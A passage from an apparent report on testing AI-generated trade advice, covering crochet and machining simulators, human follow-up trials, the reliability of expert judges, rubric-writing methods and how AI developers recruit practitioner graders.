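The compile rate depended heavily on whether a model knew CrochetPARADE, which few crocheters use. With the original prompt, 7 percent of Gemini 3.7 Flash's programs compiled. A short guide to the syntax raised this to 28 percent, and feedback from the compiler plus some automatic repairs raised it to 64 percent. A much smaller model reached 73 percent after training on valid programs, but it couldn't write a coherent pattern without something to translate.

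A program that compiles may also describe the wrong object, so CrochetBench compares a drawing of the compiled pattern with a photograph of the target. Wardle wrote a correct program for a hexagon and compared its drawing with a photograph of a real one. The similarity was 0.184, only slightly higher than the 0.176 average for drawings of models' programs compared with photographs of unrelated items. The score was low partly because yarn under tension pulls stitches into place, so software has to estimate the final shape.

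Wardle then asked four models for patterns for ten simple items, such as a circle and a small square, and crocheted all 40 patterns by hand, which took about 60 hours. He followed each pattern as literally as possible, with fixed rules for ambiguous or impossible instructions, and recorded which of eight types of error occurred. Only four patterns had no errors, and Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote all four. None of them matched the original stitch for stitch, so a grader using the original as a reference answer might have marked them down.

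The circle shows how a pattern can state the right goal and miss it. Each round of stitches adds one stitch height, H, to the radius, which lengthens the edge by 2πH. If a stitch is W wide, a flat circle therefore needs about

2πH / W

more stitches in every round than in the one before. That is roughly six for a stitch as tall as it is wide. The patterns from Kimi K3 and Inkling promised a flat circle but stopped adding stitches after the second round, which makes the edge too short and pulls the fabric into a cup. Anyone who knew the formula could find this error on paper.

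Other errors were harder to see. A model would often write a faulty row, end it with the stitch count a correct row would have produced, and base the next row on that count. A grader who read only the stitch counts would find no errors. In 14 of the 23 patterns that gave the wrong geometry, the model had named the right shape in both its description and its plan.

These results probably understate what the models can do, because Wardle switched off extended reasoning where possible. He also knew which model had written each pattern. In 32 of the 36 faulty patterns, the first error was in the description of the photograph or in the plan, before the model began writing instructions. Someone who asks in words how to crochet a flat circle, instead of supplying a photograph, would avoid some of those errors.

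### Simulated cutting

A machinist can check a plan in a similar way before cutting any metal. In *MillBill*, a language model chooses the operations and tools for a milled part, and conventional software computes each cutter's path. A simulator stores every movement and can calculate whether a cutter has passed through a given point.

To score the result, the simulator samples points on the surface of the design. At each point, it checks four places just outside the surface and four just inside, up to 0.1 millimetres away. If metal remains at all four outside places, the cutters have left too much. If metal is missing at all four inside places, they have gouged the part. The score is the percentage of the surface with neither fault. Gouging is the more serious fault, because another pass can remove spare metal but can't replace missing metal.

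The software corrects some faults itself and returns others to the language model, which revises the plan. Across 100 parts, this raised the average score from 95.6 percent on the first attempt to 97.4 percent after up to three attempts. But a standard plan reached 97.0 percent without any language model, so the high score is weak evidence of the model's knowledge of machining.

Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CNCGEN*, trained a specialised model on about 50,000 synthetic machining jobs and tested it on 800 real ones. Their checker divides the block of metal into 4-millimetre cells and compares the simulated result with the intended part. If T is the set of cells that belong to the part and R the set that the cutters should remove, then

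overcut = (cells of T removed) / (all cells of T)

residual = (cells of R left behind) / (all cells of R).

On the real jobs, overcut averaged 1.3 percent and residual 18.5 percent. Reporting the two measures separately matters because a single score for overall shape can hide a large fault. An older system that Zhou and colleagues tested on synthetic jobs scored 0.93 out of 1 for overlap with the intended shape, although it left 60 percent of the waste metal in place.

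They also tested their model without information about how much metal earlier cuts had left when it planned each cutter path. The share of jobs with exactly the right sequence of operations hardly changed, falling from 82.9 to 82.6 percent, but a combined score for removing the right metal fell from 0.90 to 0.31. A grader who read only the list of operations would have seen almost no difference between the two versions.

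Both simulators check geometry and ignore much of what happens in a workshop.

| Problem | *MillBill* | *CNCGEN* |
|---|---|---|
| Metal left on the part | Detects it within 0.1 mm | Detects it on a 4 mm grid |
| Cuts into the part | Detects them within 0.1 mm | Detects them on a 4 mm grid |
| Collisions with clamps or the tool holder | Ignores clamps; rules out only some holder collisions | Gives no score for them |
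| Clamping force | Leaves it out | Gives no score for it |
| Bending under cutting forces | Leaves it out | Leaves it out |
| Vibration | Leaves it out | Leaves it out |
| Tool wear | Leaves it out | Leaves it out |

MillBill treats a rapid move between cuts as a cut, so it would show if the cutter ran through the part during that move. A simulator of this kind could also catch a spot drill hitting a shoulder, which was one of the errors in Gemini's plans for the slender brass part. But it would show a hole under the collet block as correctly drilled, because the simulation doesn't include the block.

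*SIMMER* (2026) tests six models on turning 100 recipes into sequences of actions for a virtual kitchen with 77 possible actions and 262 objects. It aims to find latent failures, which may not stop the plan at the step where they arise. The designers of such a simulation have to decide in advance which consequences it includes. For example, a heap of oily rags in a virtual workshop would catch fire only if a programmer had made oily rags heat up.

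### People who follow a model's instructions

The trials with people mostly use short tasks. Bellos, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents*, had 12 participants make tea, sandwiches and a dessert quesadilla and apply a tourniquet. Each person did every task under three conditions, in random order: unaided, with printed steps, and with an AI assistant in a headset. The table gives the results for first attempts, before practice could help.

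| Help | Tasks completed successfully | Steps with an error | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 39% | 106 seconds |
| Printed steps | 29% | 18% | 144 seconds |
| AI assistant | 70% | 16% | 187 seconds |

People made errors in about the same share of steps with the assistant as with printed steps, but they succeeded far more often with the assistant. It watched through a camera and could interrupt when someone did a step out of order, which may have prevented the mistakes that spoil a whole task. The number of attempts was small, though. The success rate with printed steps, 28.57 percent, corresponds to two successes in seven attempts or four in 14.

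The assistant also took its steps from a stored library, and the language model mainly rephrased them and interpreted what people said. So the trial is evidence that interactive help works better than a sheet of paper, but it doesn't show whether a model would have given the right steps from its own knowledge, which a rater of trade advice needs to find out.

In *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026), an AI agent guided 20 people through a robot repair that involved attaching crocodile clips. Nineteen completed it, as confirmed by a status lamp. The lamp is a convenient test because reading it takes no experience, but it might also light up when a clip is about to slip off.

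*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a much larger trial on laboratory technique. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models during eight weeks of practical work. The group with models was not significantly more likely to complete the whole workflow.

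### Separating the advice from the follower

A trial tests both the advice and the person following it, so a skilled person can make poor advice look good. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence creates delicious, sustainable, and nutritious burgers* (2026), a model supplied only ingredients and quantities. An executive chef worked out how to prepare and cook each burger, other chefs made them, and tasters compared them with a Big Mac. The executive chef deserves part of the credit for any praise from the tasters. Similarly, an electrician testing a chatbot's wiring guide would switch off the supply even if the guide left out that step, so the trial would not reveal the omission.

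A failed attempt can be just as misleading. In *Lost in Instructions* (2026), blind participants assembled and operated household products, and their accuracy with AI-generated instructions stayed below 50 percent. One web manual had clear instructions, but pop-up adverts led several people to skip steps or do them in the wrong order. A grader who saw only the finished products might have blamed the instructions.

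Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, measured how much the success of a request depends on who follows it by giving the same message to people with different information. In a browser game, a robot asked players to steer it, connect its parts or fetch something. "Expert" players could see labels or a list of controls that "novice" players could not. When language models wrote the requests, experts succeeded 73.9 percent of the time and novices 57.5 percent. The gap was wider when people wrote them, with experts succeeding 76.2 percent of the time and novices 47.9 percent.

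The parts in the repair task had invented names such as "Vornak", and novices did better when a request also described what a part looked like. A plumber's reply to a homeowner can similarly fail if it names a fitting the homeowner has never seen.

Seeing a few labels is very different from learning a trade, but the design of Ekpo and colleagues would work for trades too. Researchers could give a chatbot's tiling guide to tilers and to beginners, and give other beginners a guide by an experienced tiler. If the tilers succeed with the chatbot's guide and the beginners succeed only with the tiler's, the chatbot probably left out something that tilers can fill in from experience. If beginners fail with both guides, the job may be too hard to learn from text. Tilers could also try to follow the chatbot's guide literally, as Wardle did with his patterns, though people can't easily ignore habits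 they no longer notice.

### Which errors each test can catch

The four kinds of wrong advice differ in how easily each test exposes them.

| Wrong advice | Formal execution | Simulation | Trial with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| False specification | Catches a figure that makes the instructions inconsistent | Catches a wrong depth of cut but not, in these systems, an unsuitable cutting speed | Catches it if the figure spoils the job during the trial |
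| Rule applied to the wrong situation | Misses it unless the program describes the situation | Catches it if the software includes the conditions that matter | Catches it if the trial reproduces those conditions for long enough |
| Missing step or warning | Catches a missing step that a later line needs | Catches it if the omission changes something the software calculates | Catches it if the follower doesn't fill the gap and the harm occurs |
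| Wrong judgement of feel, sound or look | Misses it | Misses it in these systems | Often catches it, because the follower handles the real material |

Looking up the answer is sometimes better than a trial. A car whose wheel nuts are far too tight will drive away normally, so checking the figure in the handbook is easier and more reliable. In contrast, a finisher can't look up whether the concrete slab is ready for trowelling, but if they trowel a test patch too early, they will eventually see the surface come away.

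Advice about mortar for an old brick house can be tested, but not easily. Researchers could build a small wall of soft brick, point it with cement mortar and see whether the faces of the bricks flake off. To choose the right brick, they would already have to suspect that the type of brick matters. They would also have to wait several winters or use a chamber that freezes and thaws the wall repeatedly.

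### Late, rare and dangerous failures

Many trade jobs pass inspection when they are finished but fail later. A tiler can block the drain of a new shower, flood the floor overnight and look for a leak before laying the tiles. This test will reveal a hole in the waterproofing, but not a sealant that will come loose in four years and let the timber behind the wall rot. Researchers could return to old jobs, but by then homeowners will have cleaned, drilled and repaired them, and the AI developer will have replaced the model that gave the advice.

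Rare failures need a great many trials. If each trial has a probability p of ending in a visible failure, the chance of seeing at least one in n independent trials is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose one heap of oily rags in a hundred catches fire. If ten people followed a guide that left out the warning about this, there would be a 90 percent chance that none of them had a fire. Researchers would need about 300 trials for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

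Researchers can't responsibly ask people to risk fires or electric shocks to find out whether advice is dangerous. But they can sometimes make a trial safe by ensuring that nobody uses the finished work. For example, volunteers could wire a plug that nobody connects to the mains, and an electrician could then check the cord grip and test the earth connection with a meter. The meter would reveal a disconnected earth wire, which could otherwise go unnoticed until a fault occurred. The trial still needs a practitioner, who can now inspect the finished work instead of having to imagine it from the text.

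The time and materials required also limit this method. Wardle spent between 30 and 90 minutes on each pattern, including recording its errors, and needed only yarn and a hook. Tiling a bathroom takes days and uses up tiles, so a developer could test only a few carefully chosen answers.

Even a good result doesn't prove that the explanation in the advice was right. A homeowner asks about a radiator that is cold at the top, and a chatbot says the pump is worn. It recommends fitting a new pump and then bleeding the radiator (letting out the trapped air). The radiator gets hot, and the homeowner reports that the advice worked. But trapped air alone could have caused the cold patch, in which case the new pump was a waste of money. Bleeding the radiator first and checking whether it warmed up would have shown whether the pump needed replacing.

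## Studies of practitioners as judges and as sources of criteria

Most ways of checking AI advice depend on practitioners being right. Studies have compared automated judges' verdicts with those of dietitians and lawyers, and a trial of wiring advice needs an electrician to inspect the plug. Practitioners can grade answers themselves or supply the criteria that other graders use. Both roles require sound judgement, but practitioners who supply criteria must also be able to explain theirs.

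### When experience produces good judgement

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and others whose intuition often serves them well. Although they expected to disagree about experts, they agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that a professional's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The surroundings must be regular enough to offer reliable cues to what is happening, and the person must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those cues. *Expertise in Decision Making*, by Larrick and Feiler, describes a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

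Firefighting meets the first condition, because a house that is about to collapse usually shows some sign of it. Klein found that experienced fire commanders rarely compared options. They thought of one plan, imagined carrying it out and changed it if they foresaw a problem. A machinist who reads a chatbot's plan has to do something similar, and can do it well only if past jobs have taught him what each step leads to.

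People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to pick out patients about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues to confirm his suspicions but did not wash his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. He got plenty of feedback, all of which appeared to confirm his judgment.

People can't tell by introspection which of their intuitions come from skill. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is, even when that information is poor. A developer who gives more weight to the most confident tradespeople may therefore gain no accuracy.

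In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) suggested that psychologists disagreed about experts' competence partly because they had studied different fields. Those who found experts flawed had mainly studied fields concerned with behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while those who found them competent had studied fields such as physics. In Kahneman and Klein's summary, Shanteau reported good performance among livestock judges, soil judges and grain inspectors, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and people who select staff. Experts tended to perform well when outcomes were predictable, feedback was good, and the objects they examined stayed the same during the examination. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists because they did some parts of their work well and others badly.

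None of these people is a bricklayer, but a bricklayer's work is more like a grain inspector's than a stockbroker's. Wet plaster and setting concrete are harder to judge than grain because they change by the minute.

Agreement among experts varies between fields too. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) cites correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges* (Ashton, 2012) found that wine judges agreed with each other less, on average, than experts in six other fields, including medicine and auditing. They were also less consistent when they judged the same wine twice. Direct contact with the product therefore doesn't guarantee a reliable verdict.

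High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Sports forecasters may agree because they read the same statistics, and roofers may agree because the same supplier trained them.

### A baker, a welder and a waterproofing contractor

Trades differ in how soon people find out whether they were right.

| Practitioner | Learns soon | Learns late or never |
|---|---|---|
| Baker | Whether the dough rose, and how the loaf looks and tastes | How the recipe turns out in a customer's oven |
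| Welder | Whether the surface of the weld looks sound | Whether the metal fused deep down, and whether the joint will crack after years of vibration |
| Waterproofing contractor | Whether a new shower leaks when flooded | Whether the sealant holds for ten years |

The baker comes closest to meeting both conditions. Flour and ovens vary only a little from day to day, and every batch gives a result within hours. We therefore have good reason to believe a baker who says that a chatbot's recipe makes dough too wet for a tin loaf.

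The feedback a welder gets depends on the workplace. Metal behaves predictably, but a smooth weld can be weak inside. A welder in a factory that X-rays its welds or bends samples until they break will learn which smooth welds are weak. Someone who repairs garden gates may hear only about the few welds that fall apart, and so may be less able to judge advice about how deeply a weld will fuse.

The contractor's materials may be just as regular, but the important feedback takes years to arrive, and a homeowner with a leak may call somebody else. Specialising in repairs helps only partly, because a repairer sees few of the showers that stayed dry. Suppose he has repaired 80 failed showers with membrane A and 20 with membrane B. He may conclude that A is worse. But if builders had put A in 900 showers and B in 100, about 9 percent of the A showers failed, compared with 20 percent of the B showers.

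Kahneman and Klein call this mix of strengths and weaknesses within one profession fractionated expertise, and they think it is typical. The contractor may be an excellent judge of how to fold a membrane into a corner but a poor judge of which membrane lasts. Anyone who asks him to grade advice should treat his verdicts on the two points differently, even though he may feel equally sure of both.

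Grading advice for beginners is another separate skill. A baker knows what happens when she follows a recipe, but she sees what beginners do with it only if she teaches them. Larson and Billeter (2017), in *Adaptation and Fallibility in Experts' Judgments of Novice Performers*, found evidence that skill at performing can make competition judges less accurate. They draw on adaptation level theory, the idea that people judge what they see against what they are used to. A master baker might similarly reject instructions that would give a home cook a good loaf. This is a reason to prefer graders who have taught apprentices or evening classes.

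### Nine practitioners and 40 maintenance questions

De Silva and colleagues gave 40 of their multiple-choice questions about equipment alarms, each with four options, to nine engineering practitioners, most of whom worked in operating or monitoring roles. The practitioners, who could not look anything up, averaged 45.0 percent, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. The best scored 67.5 percent and the worst 25.0 percent. The 29 language models averaged 56.0 percent on the same questions, and seven of them beat the best practitioner.

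Direct experience with air handlers or chillers did not help. The four people who reported it averaged 41.9 percent, while the top scorer claimed only basic familiarity with this kind of work.

All nine missed the same 12 questions, which the people who wrote the rules had rated as entry-level. The top model answered 10 of the 12 correctly. Bad luck is unlikely to explain so many shared misses. If all nine had guessed at random on all 40 questions, we would expect them to share only about three misses (40 × 0.75⁹). Something must have drawn them towards other answers.

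They may have been wrong. The people who wrote the rules had 10 to 15 years of operational experience and held professional certificates, but most of the nine watch sensor readings, respond to alarms and pass difficult faults to someone else. An operator who hands over a fault may never hear what caused it. In that case, years of working with chillers would not meet Kahneman and Klein's second condition.

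The questions may also have tested knowledge of written rules more than knowledge of machines. An answer counted as correct if it matched the rule author's choice. Nobody inspected a machine to confirm the fault, and the practitioners couldn't inspect one either, though a technician at work would. Some of the correct answers were vague, such as "Larger AHU problem", where AHU stands for air handling unit. On average, two practitioners chose the same option 55.4 percent of the time, more often than they matched the official answer. That could reflect a shared mistake or a shared view of what technicians usually find.

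The models' success doesn't show that their answers would help anyone repair a chiller. Most models found five of the 12 questions easy, and De Silva and colleagues noticed that the right answers to these tended to share technical words with the conditions in the question. Most models got four others wrong, and those had vaguer answers. Word matching can't fully explain the models' success, because the leading models' scores fell only slightly when the researchers hid shared words in the full test. But a model could also earn marks here by learning which causes manuals usually list for an alarm.

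The result is better evidence about how the panel was recruited than about practitioners in general. None of the nine held credentials in fault detection, so the panel shows that people can work alongside a machine for years without becoming good at diagnosing it from sensor readings. It does not show that a specialist would do worse than a model. For a fairer answer key, researchers could use repair records to collect alarms for which a technician later opened the equipment and found the fault, then ask specialists, operators and models to name the cause.

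De Silva and colleagues also asked five experts to rate a model's explanations of its answers to 27 questions. Pairs of experts agreed on a favourable rating 85 percent of the time, but their kappa was only 0.22 to 0.28. They approved most of the explanations but agreed much less about which were better or worse. The experts agreed least about a type of heat exchanger that takes detailed operating knowledge to understand, which is where a developer would most want their help.

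### What practitioners leave out

A practitioner who grades well may still write a poor rubric. Psychologists developed a family of methods called cognitive task analysis to find out how experts make decisions, including those they can't readily explain. *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research* (Swaby, Shu and colleagues, 2022) found 80 studies that had used these methods with clinicians.

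In one of the best-known examples, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter found that nurses who care for newborn babies could recognise a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how, but when the researchers asked about particular babies, they described a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few of the cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a grader working from a general textbook would have marked them wrong. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which then became the basis for a training programme.

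Experts are often said to leave out about 70 percent of their decisions when they describe a procedure. This figure is best known from small studies of surgeons describing emergency operations, and it may not apply to tilers. It also depends on how researchers count. They compile a master list of decisions, usually by combining several experts' accounts, and check how many each expert mentioned. A tiler who says "check the wall" has arguably left out two or three decisions if the list has separate entries for whether the wall is flat, dry and firm, but none if it has a single entry for the wall's condition.

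Asking several people in the same trade helps less than asking people whose omissions are independent, because people tend to leave out what has become second nature, and the same things are second nature to everyone in a trade. The technician who forgets to put the air filter in her rubric probably has colleagues who would forget it too. If three tilers each left out 70 percent of the decisions independently, together they would miss only 34 percent (0.7³). Since their omissions probably overlap more than that, they would probably miss more.

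Writing criteria also takes time. In *EXPERTLONGBENCH*, a test covering nine professional fields, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025) report that a single rubric for summarising legal cases took more than ten hours of expert effort. Their results support naming the right answer in each criterion, as the one about lime mortar did. The models they tested, which are now old, produced something for more than 67 percent of the points on experts' checklists, but when the researchers compared the content with experts' own work, the best model's F1 score was only 26.8 percent.

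### The critical decision method

Klein and his colleagues developed the critical decision method, an interview that asks experts to go back over one real incident in detail rather than give general rules. An interview with a concrete finisher might go like this.

1. The interviewer asks for a job that the finisher handled himself and where his experience changed the result. He picks a driveway that he poured on a windy afternoon, when he stopped a younger colleague from starting the final trowelling.
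2. He tells the story without interruption. The interviewer then repeats it back, and together they put the events on a timeline and mark each point where he could have acted differently.
3. The interviewer goes through those points one at a time, asking what he saw, heard and felt, what he expected to happen next and what else he considered. He may recall that the surface lost its shine sooner than usual, so he pressed it with a boot and found it soft underneath.
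4. The interviewer changes the facts. What if the driveway had been in the shade? What would a beginner have done at this point?

The finisher's answers can go almost straight into a rubric. The third step suggests the criterion "tells the user to press the surface in several places before the final trowelling". The question about beginners suggests deductions, such as for treating a dry-looking surface as proof that the slab is ready. If the interviewer had asked only for the rules of finishing concrete, the finisher might have said something too vague to score, such as "wait until it's ready".

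The method still relies on memory, and people who know how a job ended may remember their decisions as clearer than they were. Kahneman and Klein warn that researchers can't expect people to explain accurately why they made a decision, and treat the interviews as a basis for inferring what guided it. A rubric writer could check such an inference by asking other finishers about it, as the researchers did with the nurses, or by testing it on a real slab.

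Studying dramatic incidents may also miss everyday knowledge, which matters here because homeowners mostly ask chatbots about ordinary jobs. *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety*, a study of anaesthesia, instead had experts reflect on scenarios from everyday work. Other researchers watch people work, ask them to think aloud or question them afterwards with prompts, as *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques* describes. Watching is especially useful in a trade because an observer can notice steps the worker never mentioned, such as a plasterer wetting the wall, and ask about them.

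### Saying only which is better

In comparative judgement, an expert looks at two pieces of work and says which is better, then does the same with another pair. The expert doesn't have to explain the choice. Schools have used this method to assess design and technology projects, whose quality is hard to reduce to a list of criteria.

The Bradley–Terry model turns these choices into a scale. It gives each piece a strength, s, and sets the probability that an expert prefers A to B at

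P(A preferred) = s_A / (s_A + s_B).

Developers use the same model to train reward models on raters' choices. The formula looks different there because a reward, r, is the natural logarithm of s.

Suppose plumbers compare answers A and B 30 times and prefer A 20 times, then compare B and C 30 times and prefer B 20 times. A is therefore twice as strong as B, and B twice as strong as C. If C has a strength of 1, B has 2 and A has 4. The model predicts that plumbers would choose A over C in 4 / (4 + 1), or 80 percent, of comparisons, although nobody has compared them. If plumbers then compare A and C and choose A only half the time, a single scale doesn't describe their preferences well. Perhaps they judged the first two pairs on safety and this one on cost.

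The method has practical advantages for trades. A strict plumber and a lenient one may score the same answer 4 and 8 out of 10 and still agree that it is better than another. They also do not have to compare every pair. A hundred answers form 4,950 pairs, but the plumbers need to make only 500 comparisons if each answer appears in ten.

Individual choices are still unreliable. The dietitians and psychologists who compared GPT-4o with GPT-3.5 agreed with their colleagues only about three times in four. Repeated comparisons reduce this noise, but the usual measure of reliability shows only how consistently the choices rank the pieces. Plumbers who share a mistaken belief could produce a very reliable scale with the wrong answer at the top. The measure can also be too high when software picks each new pair based on earlier results.

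A large number of comparisons can also give false precision. De Silva and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to 633,252 wins and losses between language models, where a model won if it answered a question correctly and its rival did not. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 30 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which means it should win about 54 percent of such contests. The results could not separate the leading models, even though the margins of error for these two barely overlapped, because the questions came from only 118 rules and the results were far less independent than their number suggests. Similarly, 500 comparisons made by two plumbers are far from 500 independent opinions.

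The scale only ranks answers against each other, so if all 100 leave a metal case live, one will still come first. Developers could include a few answers that electricians have already discussed and agreed they would, or would not, let an apprentice follow. An answer that ranks below an unacceptable one is then probably unacceptable too.

### Rules inferred from what experts do

A rubric can also come from experts' decisions instead of their explanations. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted a formula to each clinician's decisions, estimating how much weight that person gave to each of 11 test scales. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on. It contained no extra information, but it applied the clinician's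 weights the same way every time. A checklist based on the grades a plumber gave to past answers might similarly outperform the plumber at grading routine answers, though it would miss anything unusual that he would have noticed.

Goldberg had to choose in advance which facts went into the formula, but a language model can propose rules from the raw record. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried this with mathematics tutoring. They used online conversations in which a child makes a mistake, each paired with a novice tutor's reply and an expert teacher's reply. GPT-4o read 320 of these conversations and wrote out the steps that the experts seemed to follow. For comparison, the researchers used a three-step guide that an earlier team had developed by interviewing four expert tutors.

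They then recruited people who had never tutored mathematics, gave each person one of several guides or no guide, and asked each to reply to five children's mistakes. The analysis included 456 people. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers averaged the two scores. The table shows how far the novices' scores fell below the experts'.

| Guide given to novices | Gap to the experts (points) |
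|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Written by GPT-4o without the conversations | 0.48 |
| Inferred from the conversations, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| Based on what experts said in interviews | 0.43 |
| Inferred from the conversations, any number of steps | −0.09 |

The unrestricted guide inferred from the conversations narrowed the gap by 0.52 points more than the experts' stated rules did. Cho and colleagues see this as support for Polanyi's claim that people know more than they can tell.

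Part of the difference may come from how the guides were written. A tutor using the interview guide has to classify the mistake, then choose a strategy and an intention from long lists, in which encouragement is one option among many. The inferred guide has eight direct instructions, and the second is to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, which a novice can do immediately. The guide that GPT-4o wrote without the conversations was also a list of direct instructions but did less well, so the experts' replies probably contributed something. But that guide's advice about encouragement came near the end, and the researchers think this may have mattered too.

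Most of the measured gain was in caring, where replies based on the inferred guide scored 0.82 points higher than replies based on the experts' stated rules. The difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. In a trade, usefulness would matter much more, because a friendlier explanation of how to wire a plug is no improvement if the reader still leaves the earth wire loose.

In a separate experiment where GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, the inferred rules scored higher on usefulness than general teaching tips from two university websites, but not on the combined score. This suggests the rules captured something about teaching mathematics as well as about being kind.

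The same model wrote the rules and graded the results, so it may have favoured its own guide. The main findings held when Grok did the grading, but Grok is also a language model. Eight people with tutoring experience also graded 40 replies. The rank correlation between their average scores and GPT-4o's was 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, so GPT-4o was a weaker judge of usefulness, which matters more for trades.

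These human grades also show why one practitioner's judgment is rarely enough. Six tutors graded each reply, and their average grade had a reliability of 0.81 on one set of replies and 0.77 on the other, where 1 is perfect. The standard formula for averaged ratings implies that a single tutor's grades would have had a reliability of only about 0.4.

Online tutoring is an unusually easy case for this method because the expert works entirely in text. A transcript of a plasterer at work would include a few remarks but not how hard he presses the trowel. Video would add his movements, but not what he feels through the handle. The closest equivalent in a trade is advice that practitioners have already written, such as a supplier's replies to customers or an instructor's corrections to apprentices' plans. Analyzing enough of these with a model might reveal that experienced bricklayers ask how old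 a house is before they recommend a mortar, even if no bricklayer had thought to include that in a rubric.

A model that learns from behaviour will also pick up habits that make no difference or do harm. It would learn a useful habit from the laser builders who kept one lead short without knowing why, but a dangerous one from the father who replaced his fuse wire with coat-hanger wire. It couldn't tell the two apart from the behaviour alone, so it would need records of which lasers worked and what happened when a circuit developed a fault.

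## Bringing practitioners into training and evaluation

Developers can use practitioners' knowledge only if they hire practitioners, and the companies that find graders for them recruit mainly for office work.

### Whom AI companies hire

Much of the public information comes from recruiters, who benefit from making the work look lucrative. Mercor, which supplies contractors to AI developers, pays 30,000 people more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 each. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports that platforms like Mercor offer specialised professionals $100 an hour or more. If both figures are right, most contractors either work little more than an hour a day or earn much less than that rate.

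Pay is far lower elsewhere. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 people in the United States who train and test AI systems. Their median pay was $15 an hour, and 87 percent said they regularly received tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. The union and advocacy group behind the survey both campaign for better conditions, and unhappy workers may have been more likely to respond. Google's contractors divide its raters into generalists and more specialised "super raters", according to a Guardian report reposted in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). Most of the first recruits were teachers. Google says the ratings help measure how well its systems work but don't directly affect its models.

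Medicine has a better documented example. For HealthBench, OpenAI recruited 262 physicians who between them had practised in 60 countries. The physicians wrote criteria for judging answers to 5,000 health conversations, and a language model used those criteria to score the answers. The criteria are public, so anyone can check what a score was based on.

GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 test of professional work, covers 44 occupations, but OpenAI chose only occupations in which at least 60 percent of the tasks involve no physical or manual work. The list includes supervisors of production workers but not the workers themselves.

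OpenAI does not seem to have relaxed this limit since. In 2026 the recruiter Handshake AI was running Project Stagecraft, in which 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers wrote tasks from their occupations for ChatGPT. According to Business Insider's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT* (2026), they are told in the training guide to focus on "knowledge work, not manual labor". The project's list of jobs includes ranchers, sculptors and mechanical engineering technicians, but every step of a task has to be digital, so a rancher could contribute a feed budget but not a lesson in moving a frightened cow.

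Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* suggests that AI benchmarks cover few manual occupations. It compares 29 benchmarks with the US government's list of 923 occupations, and counts an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks has five or more test questions. The benchmarks cover 193 of 541 occupations in the twelve job families with published figures, which include law, management and healthcare. Subtracting these figures from the totals leaves 15 of 382 covered in the other ten families, which include construction, repair, factory work and food preparation. Mercor sells the services of experts who could fill this gap, so it has a reason to draw attention to it. It also left out benchmarks that ask for advice, such as Rahman and colleagues' repair questions, and calls its results provisional.

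Much less is known about tradespeople who grade answers. There seem to be no published figures for how many of them the large developers hire or what they pay. ACHR News' *Five tips for HVAC contractors thinking about adding chatbots* gives one small example, a heating and cooling contractor whose customer chatbot, Erin, draws on the company's blog and on knowledge from its managers and technicians. The company made safety a priority when it set Erin up. This is evidence that a trade firm can put its staff's knowledge into a chatbot, but not that Erin's advice is good.

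### Collecting real questions

A developer who wants to involve practitioners first needs the questions that people really ask. Akyürek and colleagues asked lawyers and finance professionals for questions that they or their clients cared about, and discouraged exam-style questions. About 47 percent of the law questions and 26 percent of the finance questions take a non-expert's point of view. But professionals wrote all of them and may have included details that a real client would leave out.

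Chat logs preserve a homeowner's own words. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI already has contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, which can include sensitive personal information. A question about a boiler might come with an address and photographs of somebody's kitchen. A developer should ask permission to use the question and remove anything that identifies the household, but keep the state or country, because the right answer may depend on the location.

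Service calls are another good source of cases. ACHR News' *ChatGPT said it was the capacitor* describes homeowners who trust a chatbot's wrong diagnosis. (A capacitor is the part that helps an air conditioner's motor start.) The technician who takes such a call can find out what the customer asked, what the chatbot answered and what was wrong with the machine, and few other sources provide all three. However, customers whose advice worked have no reason to call, so these cases are useful for finding kinds of error but not for estimating how common they are.

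### Deciding who checks what

Practitioners can't read every answer, so a developer has to send each one to the cheapest grader likely to catch its mistakes. The choice of grader depends on the kind of mistake and how much harm it would do.

| Likely mistake | If it would waste an hour or a little material | If it could injure someone or stay hidden for years |
|---|---|---|
| False specification | Automated judge with the manual | Automated judge with the manual, then a practitioner who confirms that the manual fits the job |
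| Rule applied to the wrong situation | Automated judge that first lists the facts the answer depends on | Practitioner |
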